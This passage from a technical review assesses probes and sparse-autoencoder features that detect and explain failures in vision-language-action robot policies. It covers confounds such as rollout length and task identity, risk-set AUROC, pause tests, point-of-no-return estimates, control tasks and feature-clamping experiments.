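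The step counts in this example come from *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 500 rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT, the version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, on one of the LIBERO suites. Successful rollouts took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones took 28. The number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000.

Using each rollout's highest score instead of the sum reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If every score were random, the highest of the 41 scores (13 from the successful rollout and 28 from the failed one) would be equally likely to occur at any step. It would therefore come from the failed rollout 28 times out of 41, giving an AUROC of 0.68.

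Li and colleagues tested four detectors, none of which is a trained probe. Three measure how much the policy's planned actions change in response to a reworded instruction, a slightly altered image or noise added to the activations. The fourth measures action consistency. The table gives the AUROC for whole rollouts and for the first five planning steps, which every rollout reached.

| Detector | Whole rollout | First five steps |
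|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Altered image | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Noise in the activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Action consistency | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Over the first five steps, none of the four detectors was clearly better than chance, but only 14 of the 500 rollouts failed, so the test could easily have missed a modest signal. Li and colleagues therefore repeated it in scenes with a distracting mug, where 51 of 500 rollouts failed. The reworded-instruction detector scored 0.600 over the first five steps, and the other three scored between 0.509 and 0.524.

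Rollout length accounts for only part of the drop in the table. The first five planning steps cover only 40 robot actions, and many mistakes happen later. Even a detector that correctly recognises a dropped bowl at step 20 would score near chance on those first five steps. Scores on the first five steps may therefore understate how well a detector recognises errors, although scores on whole rollouts overstate it.

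Li and colleagues did not run SAFE or check whether published detectors benefit from rollout length. *SAFE* acknowledges in its appendix that a detector that only counts time would be perfect on LIBERO, so its LIBERO comparison cut all of a task's rollouts to the length of the shortest one. Rollouts in SimplerEnv and on the real arm last a fixed time whatever the outcome. Step count therefore can't explain how SAFE separates successes from failures within a task.

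Length could still affect comparisons between tasks, because the cut-off varies by task. SAFE-MLP's running total can rise higher in a task cut at step 300 than in one cut at step 100. If longer tasks also fail more often, this difference will raise an AUROC pooled across tasks. Computing the AUROC separately for each task avoids the problem.

Fixed-length rollouts also keep recording after a success, so they show the finished task, such as a closed drawer. In two successful real-arm rollouts shown in *SAFE*, the failure score stopped rising once the task was complete. A probe that recognises a finished task gets a higher AUROC, but this doesn't help it warn of a failure.

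### Comparing rollouts that are still running

A risk-set comparison removes the effect of rollout length without discarding the later steps. At each step, it includes only the rollouts that are still running and computes the AUROC from their scores so far. Li and colleagues borrowed this method from survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death. The table shows five invented rollouts at step 12.

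| Outcome | Last step | Score from counting steps | Score from a useful probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | – | – |
| Success | 16 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Success | 20 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Failure | 28 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Failure | 28 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The first success has already ended, so it is excluded. Counting steps gives the other four rollouts the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The useful probe scores the failure higher in three of the four failure-success pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75.

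In the scenes with the distracting mug, this comparison changed the ranking of the four detectors. The reworded instruction had an AUROC of about 0.6 at each of the first seven steps, while the other three stayed near chance until around step 8. By about step 12, action consistency and noise in the activations had overtaken it, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79. The test on the first five steps ended before this later signal appeared.

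The late results are less certain because many successful rollouts had already ended. Only 85 to 175 rollouts remained, and slow successes were overrepresented among them. A late AUROC therefore measures how well a detector separates failures from slow successes. A monitor has to make the same distinction at that point in a rollout, but the result doesn't apply to successes in general.

Labels for individual steps can also correlate with time. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) label the steps of a failed rollout as failing after a cutoff. The cutoff is the time by which a fixed share of successful rollouts had reached the stage that the failed rollout never reached, or the last drop if that came earlier. This rule is reasonable, but it places the failing steps late in their rollouts, while the normal steps come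 from all parts of successful rollouts. A classifier given only the step number would show how much of the result timing alone could explain.

### Pausing the robot

A risk-set comparison shows whether a detector has information beyond elapsed time, but the detector's score may still rise with time. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) tested whether policies that remember earlier camera images depend on elapsed time. One policy had to move a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Two five-second pauses, with nothing changing in the scene, reduced its successes from 47 to 16 out of 50. It usually pressed the button too early, as if it had been moving the cube during the pause. Keeping the images from the pauses out of its memory restored its success rate to about the original level.

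The same test would work for a probe. The experimenter holds the robot still for five seconds at a harmless moment, then scores the recording with and without the pause. If the score after the pause is clearly higher when the pause is included, the detector is responding to elapsed time. SAFE-MLP would fail this test whenever its output during the pause is above zero, because its running total never falls. The experimenter must impose the pause, since a robot that stalls by itself may be failing.

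A detector can still depend on elapsed time when time is left out of its inputs. Zhang and An trained a policy without time stamps, and it still succeeded in only 21 of 50 rollouts with pauses, because images from the pauses filled part of its memory. An LSTM detector could similarly learn to count the activations it has received.

### Splitting by rollout, starting state and task

A probe's score also depends on how researchers divide the data into training and test sets. Consecutive steps of a rollout are nearly identical, so randomly assigning steps to the two sets would test the probe on near copies of its training data. All the steps of a rollout should therefore go into the same set. But two rollouts from the same starting state can also be nearly identical, especially in a simulator with a deterministic policy.

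A probe can still recognise the task when the starting states are new. In the earlier example, where eight of ten pot attempts and one of ten mug attempts failed, a detector that only tells the two tasks apart would have an AUROC of 0.85, counting ties as half.

Holding out whole tasks prevents the probe from scoring well by memorising each task's failure rate. Computing the AUROC within each task also prevents this, even when the training set includes those tasks. If neither is possible, researchers should at least report the score of a detector that outputs each task's average failure rate.

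### Mahato and Ren's test with a blocked camera

Reused starting states and image changes both matter in Mahato and Ren's June 2026 study, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They monitored OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, with 100 rollouts per condition. The policy succeeded in 57 rollouts with clean images and 17 with a black rectangle covering part of the image.

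The researchers recorded one activation per step from inside layer 8, 10 or 16 and trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. A program set the failure time to the first drop, wrong grasp or long stall, or to the time limit if it found none of these. Nobody checked these times by hand. The researchers counted the last 20 steps before the failure as positive in training, but only the last 15 in testing.

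At layer 16, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 on failed rollouts with the blocked image. A simpler score, based on the difference between the average activations of failed and successful rollouts, reached 0.654. A score based on how much the actions varied under small image changes reached 0.496, which is about chance.

The test rollouts used the same tasks, starting states and random seed as the training rollouts. The black rectangle's placement was also the same, because it depended only on the seed, task, rollout number and step. The test rollouts may therefore have nearly repeated the training rollouts, and the probe could have achieved its excellent result by memorising what came before each failure. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their results do not show that the probe can predict failures in independent rollouts.

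One of their additional experiments fits this explanation. When the probe gave a warning, they replaced the robot's action with a dummy action or made the robot repeat its last one. The rollouts then no longer followed the same course as those used for training, and the AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.815 with the dummy action and 0.740 with the repeated action. These responses also changed how the robot moved, so the drop doesn't prove that the probe had memorised the training rollouts.

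Time could also explain the AUROC of 0.972, which compares steps within failed rollouts. In a rollout that fails at the time limit, all the positive steps come at the end, so a step counter would rank them perfectly.

Mahato and Ren tested whether the probe detected only the black rectangle by applying it, without retraining, to rollouts with a shifted camera image. Its AUROC fell to 0.689. This is above chance, so the probe had learned something besides the rectangle, but that could be general image quality or progress through the task. The starting states were again the same as in training. With successful rollouts included, the probe's AUROC was 0.725 and the simpler score's was 0.731, so the probe no longer had a large lead.

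A third test changed the colours of the image, but all 100 rollouts succeeded, so the researchers could not compute an AUROC. This is surprising, because 43 of the 100 rollouts with clean images had failed.

Finally, they counted how often the probe would interrupt a robot with a clean camera image. It averaged 3.32 warnings per rollout. The three headline figures measure different things, so the probe can give this many warnings and still have an AUROC of 0.972.

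| Result | Rollouts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.972 | Failed, blocked image | Whether steps just before a failure score higher than other steps |
| AUROC 0.689 | Failed, shifted image | The same, under an image change absent from training |
| 3.32 warnings per rollout | Clean image, any outcome | How often the score passes a fixed threshold |

The AUROC depends only on the order of scores within failed rollouts, so it doesn't show whether scores in clean rollouts stay below a threshold.

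The threshold rule also made frequent warnings likely. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all step scores from the same clean rollouts they used to count warnings, so 5% of the steps had to exceed it, however good the probe was. These rollouts averaged 3.32 warnings of three steps each, and warnings were active 2.63% of the time, which implies an average rollout of about 380 steps. About 19 of those steps would exceed the threshold. There were fewer warnings than that because each required two consecutive steps above the threshold, followed by a short waiting period.

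Setting the threshold from the highest score in each successful rollout, as conformal methods do, would limit false alarms per rollout instead of per step. Some of the 3.32 warnings may also be correct, since the policy often failed with clean images too. So 3.32 is not a false-positive rate, though it does show that this probe and threshold would often interrupt the robot.

A stronger version of the study would use new starting states and seeds, checked failure times, and a threshold set on separate clean rollouts. Mahato and Ren also suggest comparing the probe with a detector that uses only the camera images, because their results do not show that the activations add information beyond the images. Another useful test would be whether the probe can separate the 17 successes from the 83 failures that share the blocked image, since a probe that detects only the rectangle could not.

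### Testing whether an alarm comes in time

A probe that passes these checks may still detect a failure too late to prevent it. Podolinsky and colleagues compared alarm times with the onset of the mistake, but a robot can often recover after that. To measure how much time remains, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) estimated the point of no return, the step after which the policy almost never succeeds.

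They recorded 500 rollouts of OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and saved the full state of the simulator at each step. They then restored 838 states from 51 failed rollouts. From each one, they let the policy try to finish the task four times, with some randomness in its actions. A state's recoverability is the share of these attempts that succeed.

| Restored step | 100 | 140 | 180 | 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
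| Successful continuations | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Rogers and colleagues define the point of no return as the first tested step from which recoverability stays at or below 10%. With four continuations, this means that all four must fail at that step and at every later tested step. In the example, the point of no return is step 180, so an alarm at step 150 would be in time and one at step 200 would be too late.

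Their detector is a logistic classifier that receives activations averaged over the last 40 steps. One version uses the activations directly, and the other uses sparse features computed from them. Over all steps of the test rollouts, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.81. Tracking elapsed time raises these figures, because late steps come almost entirely from failed rollouts. Within the first 80 steps, the AUROC was 0.68.

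Before the point of no return, the version with sparse features had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79), and the direct version had 0.65. This test compared 25 failures with successful rollouts at matching times, so rollout length could not raise the scores. The next table shows how the sparse version's alarms performed at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Failures caught in time | False-positive rate | Median time before the point of no return |
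|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 64% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 55% | 25% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 33% | 14% | 70 steps |

None of these thresholds would suit a robot that stops at every alarm. The lowest threshold catches most failures in time but interrupts nearly two thirds of the successful rollouts. The highest still interrupts one in seven successful rollouts and catches only a third of the failures in time.

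Differences in difficulty between tasks may also explain much of the AUROC of 0.71. The test set contained new rollouts but no new tasks, and OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% when putting two pots on the stove to 80% when placing a book in a caddy. These rates imply that a detector given only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 rollouts. Rogers and colleagues do not report a task-only baseline, and this comparison is rough because the 0.71 comes from the test before the point of no return, which covers fewer rollouts.

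The choice of layer increases this concern. The activations came from layer 0 of the language model and were averaged over the image tokens. At that layer, the policy has hardly begun to combine the image with the instruction, so the activations mainly represent the scene.

The point of no return is also uncertain. If the policy has a 25% chance of recovering from a state, there is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that all four continuations will fail. The randomness in the actions can also shift the estimate in either direction. In one rollout, the original policy was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but some of the randomised continuations shook free. The randomised continuations also dropped objects they were carrying more often than the original policy did.

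The time limit also affects the estimate. Continuations with fewer than 100 steps left succeeded only 0.2% of the time, compared with about 20% with 200 left. Rogers and colleagues therefore excluded points of no return after step 420 of 520 when they calculated the AUROC of 0.71.

The estimate describes what this policy can do within the time limit, not what is physically possible. A person might easily free a gripper from the microwave long after the policy can no longer recover. An alarm after the point of no return can therefore still be useful if it calls an operator or prevents damage, but it is too late if the same policy just continues.

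### Testing a probe on random labels

Large probes make all these false results more likely because they can memorise more. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang developed for language models, measure this risk by replacing the real labels with random ones that a probe can learn only by memorising them.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real and random labels its selectivity.

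| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels but much better at memorising random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of what the language model represents. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units kept the accuracy and raised selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe, did not consistently raise selectivity.

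For a robot policy, one could give each starting state a random label and apply it to every rollout from that state. If a probe trained on some of these rollouts predicts the random labels of others, it can recognise starting states. This control would suit Mahato and Ren's design, where the test reused the starting states from training. It would be uninformative with entirely new starting states, because every probe would score at chance on the random labels.

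Another control keeps the effects of time and task but removes the link to behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to language models by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position in the text. On average, AUROC was higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, by 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so the probes detected more than position.

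For a robot, one would shuffle the outcomes at each step among the rollouts of the same task that are still running, then train a control probe on the shuffled outcomes. If eight of ten rollouts of the pot task fail, eight are still labeled "failed" after the shuffle, but not necessarily the same eight. The control probe can therefore learn from the task and the time but not from how a particular attempt is going. If the real probe had an AUROC of 0.80 and the control probe 0.75, most of the real probe's performance above chance (0.50) would come from task and time.

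Two papers criticise selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task with a fixed random label per word is unlike real language, because the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that accuracy on random labels also depends on the network under study. Replacing the trained language model with one that had random weights substantially lowered accuracy on the control task for all three methods tested. A high control score can therefore come from activations that identify each word clearly, as well as from a probe that is too large.

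Low selectivity seriously weakens the claim that a policy represents its own errors, but it matters less when the probe is used only as a monitor. An operator can use a large probe that gives timely alarms on new tasks with few false positives, even if it can also memorise random labels well.

### A short checklist

1. Score rollouts at equal times or compare only those still running. Report the AUROC of the step count alone.
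2. Pause the robot from outside and check that the score afterwards is the same with and without the pause.
3. Keep each rollout in one set and use new starting states and seeds for testing.
4. Hold out whole tasks or compute the AUROC within each task. Report the score of a detector that knows only the task.
5. Test on an image change absent from training, and compare successes with failures under the same change.
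6. Set the threshold on separate successful rollouts and count false alarms per rollout.
7. Compare alarm times with the onset of the mistake and, in simulation, with the point of no return.
8. Train the same probe on labels shuffled within each task and time step.

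## Explaining what went wrong inside the policy

An operator who sees a failure score of 0.9 knows to respond but not how. If the gripper is about to miss the pot, moving it a few centimetres may be enough. If the arm is heading for the wrong pot, it has to turn back, and if the pot has rolled off the table, only a person can help. To get more than a score from the activations, researchers have trained the probe to predict the type of failure, probed for physical quantities such as an object's position, or split the activations into components they can name.

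### Predicting the type of failure

VLA-TuG, a probe by Podolinsky and colleagues, predicts a failure type along with its score. An LSTM condenses the activations so far into one vector. One small network computes the score from this vector, and another computes a probability for each of the ten failure types in the labels. The loss for the failure types applies only to steps labelled as failing and gives rare types extra weight.

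Another loss trains the LSTM's vector to match a description of what the robot is doing. Podolinsky and colleagues took the labelling model's short phrases for each three-second window, such as "reaching for mug", and converted them into vectors with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The loss trains the probe's output at each step to be closer to the vector of the correct phrase than to those of the other phrases in the training set. This could help on new tasks, because reaching for a mug and reaching for a bowl have similar descriptions. However, the text loss changed the accuracy of the first guess by less than one point on average. Training on the failure type and the score together added three to four points over training on the type alone.

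The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of each type's failures that the probe identified correctly at its first alarm, averaged across types. After Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rarest types, always guessing the most common type would score 14.3% on LIBERO-X and 20% on the real arm. The last column shows the score for always naming the three most common types.

| What the unseen tasks contain | First guess, seen | First guess, unseen | Top three, seen | Top three, unseen | Three most common, unseen |
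|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 34.2 | 25.5 | 65.1 | 59.9 | 42.9 |
| New combinations | 35.6 | 22.6 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| New skills | 33.6 | 20.3 | 69.4 | 56.3 | 39.0 |
| Real arm | 54.3 | 21.7 | 88.2 | 70.4 | 32.6 |

On unseen tasks, the first guess is too unreliable to use for choosing a correction. The top three guesses are more useful. For example, an operator could prepare for the most dangerous of the three possibilities. The top-three result for the real arm looks better than it is, because three random guesses would score 60%.

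Some of the probe's accuracy on seen tasks may come from identifying the task. A button-pressing task can't fail by leaving a drawer half open, for example, so the task alone rules out some failure types. Podolinsky and colleagues compare the probe only with baselines that don't use the task.

Labelling every step of a failed rollout as failing gave better predictions of the mistake's type at the first alarm than VLA-TuG's pre-onset labels did, by up to 7 points on unseen LIBERO-X tasks. But when both versions were tested at the true onset of the mistake, the pre-onset version was slightly better. The advantage at the first alarm therefore probably arose because that alarm came later, when the type of mistake was easier to recognise.

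Even a correct failure type describes only what a person could see in the video. If the gripper closes short of the bowl, the label "grasp failure" is accurate, but as Ahmed and colleagues point out, an observer can't tell whether the policy estimated the bowl's position incorrectly or closed the gripper too early.

### Probing for positions and movements

A probe for the bowl's position could help separate these two explanations. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate the 3D positions of objects from layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT. The simulator supplied the correct positions for 50,000 training examples.

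The probe worked best when pooling kept the rough layout of the image. When Zhang and colleagues condensed the image tokens into a 4 × 4 grid, the probe explained 96.8% of the variance in position. It explained 92.6% when they averaged all the image tokens into one, and 81.5% when they used only the last input token.

ProbeAct combines the estimated positions with hand-written rules:

- If the gripper closes completely during a grasp, it is empty.
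- If the hand rises but the object's estimated height stays the same, the gripper has left the object behind.
- If the gripper snaps shut while the hand is carrying something, the object has fallen.

Suppose the hand rises 6 centimetres after closing on a pot, and the pot's estimated height changes by 0.3 centimetres. The second rule then reports a missed grasp. A constant error in the estimated height doesn't affect the result, because the rule compares changes. The other two rules need only the robot's own sensors, so part of ProbeAct's benefit may not come from the policy's activations.

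After a failure, ProbeAct first pushes the hand back and lets the policy try again. If the policy fails again in the same place, ProbeAct steers later movements around that place. On LIBERO-Plus, this raised the success rate from 69.6% to 74.1%. In one suite it rescued 151 of 2,591 attempts, but 73 attempts are missing from the groups that Zhang and colleagues report. These may be attempts in which only the unassisted policy succeeded.

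Zhang and colleagues also compared the probe's estimate with where the policy first closed the gripper. They used 300 rollouts in which the objects were arranged differently than in the training data.

| Outcome | Error of the probe's estimate | Distance from hand to object when the gripper first closed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failure | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

In failed rollouts, the activations thus contained a much better estimate of the object's position than the robot's movement suggested. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy perceives the scene accurately and that the problem lies only in the stage that produces actions. That conclusion is too strong, because the probe's error was three times as large in failed rollouts, and 10 centimetres (12.4 according to the paper's text) is enough to miss a handle. The hand may also have gone to a different object,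 which would mean the policy chose the wrong target, not that it failed to use the position.

Other probes estimate properties of the movement. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes on π0.5's action expert to predict the action's direction and the gripper's state, then tested whether the probes' confidence predicted failure on LIBERO. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest signal they found, ahead of the gripper probe's confidence and measures based on the policy's attention to the image. Replacing the direction labels with random ones showed that meaningful labels mattered. However, each signal summarised a whole rollout, so differences in rollout length may have contributed to the result, which also doesn't show that a warning would come in time.

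*Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* trains a probe only on successful rollouts to predict which point the gripper will try to grasp, and proposes using it as a lightweight failure monitor. Probes for physical quantities generally don't require anyone to collect failures, because their labels come from the simulator or the robot's sensors.

### Sparse autoencoders

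All these probes look for something that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a set of components from unlabelled activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each one represents. It rewrites an activation h as

ĥ = b + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₘuₘ

Here b is a constant vector, and each u is a direction of length 1, called a feature. The numbers a₁ to aₘ are zero or positive and state how strongly each feature is on. An encoder computes them from h, and training minimises

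loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second keeps most features off, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them on.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, h = (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has three features, u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0, 1) and u₃ = (0.6, 0.8). With b = 0 and λ = 0.1, two combinations rebuild h perfectly:

| Combination | Result | Loss |
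|---|---|---|
| 1.2u₁ + 1.6u₂ | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 |
| 2u₃ | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 |

Training pushes toward the second, which uses one feature instead of two. If this activation occurs whenever the gripper holds a pot, u₃ may come to represent "pot grasped", although neither of the two original numbers does so alone.

Ahmed and colleagues' method, MIND, uses such features to detect and explain failures. For layer 20 of OpenVLA, where each activation has 4,096 numbers, they trained autoencoders with 16,384 features, of which about 40 to 50 are active at a time. On one LIBERO suite, the autoencoder's reconstruction missed 22% of the variance in activations from rollouts with new starting states, and MIND cannot detect any sign of failure in that missing part.

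### Testing the names on new rollouts

A person can name a feature by inspecting the moments when it is strongest, but the name may not fit other rollouts. Ahmed and colleagues therefore chose a list of concepts before examining any features. State concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every frame with the concepts that apply.

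A feature can receive a name if it meets three conditions:

- The concept is true in at least 90% of the cases in which the feature is on.
- The feature is on in at least 5% of the cases in which the concept is true.
- The feature has been on at least 50 times.

If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one it covers best. The name must then meet the same conditions across at least five rollouts that were not used to choose it. For OpenVLA, these rollouts included new starting states and a task that MIND had never used. Individual neurons, random directions and the features of an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no names that passed.

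The 5% condition is much weaker than the 90% one. Suppose "pot grasped" is true on 2,000 vectors and a feature is on for 200 vectors, 188 of them among those 2,000. Its precision is 94% and its coverage is 9.4%, so it meets both conditions. The pot is almost certainly in the gripper when this feature is on, but it may well be there when the feature is off. Nevertheless, when a concept's features stay off, MIND describes the concept as something the policy did not represent. On the real robot, a simple linear probe could detect every concept on the list, including those for which MIND had no named feature, so the lack of an active named feature is weak evidence that the policy lacks the information.

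### Splitting an alarm into named parts

MIND's monitor receives five numbers for each named feature. They describe whether the feature is on now, how often it was on during the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it recently switched on or off. A linear classifier computes the failure score from these numbers. If z_j is the current value of number j, z̄_j its average in successful rollouts and w_j its weight, then

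score − average successful score = Σ w_j (z_j − z̄_j)

Each term is one number's contribution to the alarm. The next table shows an invented example with three features. It uses only one number per feature, the share of the last 16 frames in which the feature was on.

| Feature | Weight | Average in successes | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
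| Gripper near the pot | −1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1 × −0.3 = 0.3 |
| Pot grasped | −3 | 0.5 | 0 | −3 × −0.5 = 1.5 |

The contributions add up to 2.8. If the average successful score is −2, the current score is 0.8, which a sigmoid turns into 0.69. More than half of the increase comes from the missing grasp and about a third from the repeated signal to close the gripper. A language model with 7 billion parameters writes a short note from the largest contributions and the record of active features, for example that the policy closed the gripper repeatedly but never grasped the pot.

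The split is exact, but it depends on the classifier's weights. Features that usually activate together can share the weight in many ways without changing the score much. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by retraining the monitor 20 times on resampled data. The concept that contributed most to an alarm stayed among the top three in a median of 90% to 95% of the retrained monitors, so the explanations were fairly stable.

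### How well MIND detects and explains failures

Ahmed and colleagues trained a second monitor on the full activations to measure what the named features leave out. The table gives AUROC over whole rollouts.

| Policy and tasks | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial suite | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object suite | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, Goal suite | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
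| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Named features work about as well as full activations in all six settings. With π0.5 in simulation, they also cut false alarms from 6% to 3%, but across 88 successful rollouts that is a difference of only two or three false alarms. The 0.991 figure comes from a monitor based on decision trees, so the exact split into contributions doesn't apply to it.

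Rollout length probably doesn't explain the early alarms. A rule that raised an alarm when a rollout ran longer than 95% of successful ones did so 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, depending on the policy and tasks. The named features responded 10 to 28 steps after the failure began.

On the real robot, the confidence intervals for both monitors' performance included chance. The operator usually stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after the mistake, so the recordings contained little failing behaviour. Another version of MIND's monitor detected 8 of 11 failures on the stove task and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts. This result is probably somewhat optimistic because Ahmed and colleagues highlight the best of several versions.

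MIND's explanations of failures were much less reliable than detection. On the stove task, its note named the right failure in 3 of the 8 cases that could be checked. It often confused a lid the robot never grasped with one it failed to place, because features for holding the lid activated briefly even in attempts without a grasp. In simulation, the note was right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and about a third of π0.5's. A fixed rule applied to the same record did about as well, so a better language model alone would probably not help much. With OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and motion matched the record. The notes are therefore better as summaries of active features than as diagnoses of the failure.

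### Features that appear in failed rollouts

Rogers and colleagues searched for features linked to the outcome rather than to a list of concepts. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on OpenVLA's activations. For each feature, they scored every rollout by the feature's highest average activation over any 40 consecutive steps, then checked how the 30 highest-scoring rollouts had ended. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 had failed, and for feature 1578, 28 had succeeded. About half of all rollouts succeeded.

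Feature 480 typically activated strongly while the arm was almost still near its target, so it may detect that the robot is already stuck rather than what caused it. Rollout length and task difficulty may also have contributed to its high scores, but the 29 failures came from four different tasks, so the feature does more than recognise a single task.

To find the events leading up to these states, Rogers and colleagues located the strongest lasting rise in each feature and had a vision-language model describe the video at that point. They tested each description by using it to predict whether the feature would be on in new clips. Across 12 feature-task pairs, the average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they swapped the descriptions between features. One description, of an open gripper approaching a pot, scored only 0.42.

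### How general the features are

A feature-based explanation is only useful if the features mean the same thing in a new rollout. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) found that most features in π0.5 and OpenVLA were active only in a narrow set of rollouts or scenes. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann's team classified at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts features with similar measures, such as the share of rollouts in which a feature appears and how long it stays active. A classifier trained on hand-checked features then sorts the rest.

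Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lack of general features to the method. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame before training their autoencoder, while MIND trains on each token separately and tests every name on new rollouts. MIND did find useful general features. Its results don't contradict the earlier count for OpenVLA, because only between 28 and 59 of the 16,384 features in each autoencoder kept their names at new starting states, which is also fewer than one in 200. Other features may be general without matching a concept on the list. Ahmed and colleagues did not apply their naming rule to an autoencoder trained on averaged tokens, so it is unclear how much the averaging mattered.

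### Information that is present and information that is used

Like any successful probe, a feature that matches "gripper closing next" shows only that the information is available, not that the policy uses it to close the gripper. For example, ProbeAct's probe could estimate an object's position far more accurately than the policy could move to it.

Researchers can test whether the policy uses a feature by changing the feature while the robot runs and observing whether the robot's actions change. Ahmed and colleagues did this with OpenVLA in simulation by clamping one feature, holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value at every step. They measured the share of steps in which the arm moved in the direction implied by the feature's name. As controls, they clamped other features in the same way and added random vectors of equal length.

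| Suite and named movement | No change | Named feature clamped | Other features clamped | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, +x | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Object, up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Spatial, down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

For 12 of the 14 movements tested, clamping one feature raised the share from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00, while the controls never raised it by more than 0.08. The other two were downward movements, which required changing several features together to get the full effect. This is good evidence that these features influence OpenVLA's movements.

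In the same test on π0.5, clamping a feature labelled as +x movement reduced the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave 0.48. Clamping a feature labelled −x raised that share to 1.00, and the policy's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal for directions learned by supervised probes, so the autoencoder was not the cause. The features most effective at producing +x movement were also poor predictors, with a precision of at most 0.37 for their own label. A feature can therefore predict an action very well and still push the robot the opposite way, which matters when using a probe's direction to correct the policy.

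These tests support MIND's names for movements, but they do not show that the features behind an alarm caused the failure. Clamping holds a feature above its normal range for the whole rollout, so it shows what the feature can do but doesn't establish its effect at ordinary strength before a particular mistake. The 14 movements tested also did not include closing the gripper, which is central to some of MIND's explanations. In one OpenVLA failure that Ahmed and colleagues describe, the feature for closing the gripper supplied 30% of the evidence for the alarm. Another 32% came from features that were inactive but are active in every ordinary frame. These percentages explain the score from the monitor's classifier, which the policy doesn't use.

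Some of the features may be consequences of the failure. "Pot grasped" stays off after a missed grasp because the gripper is empty. Turning the feature on would not put a pot in the gripper, and might only make the arm continue to the stove without one.

To test directly whether a suspected feature helped cause a mistake, an experimenter could restore the simulator to a state shortly before the mistake and run the policy from there many times. In some runs, the experimenter would set the suspected feature to its usual level in successful rollouts, and in others change a random feature by the same amount. If adjusting the suspected feature prevented clearly more failures than changing random ones, the suspected feature would probably be part of the cause. Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Rogers and colleagues ran such a test.

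## What a probe can and cannot show about the policy's goal

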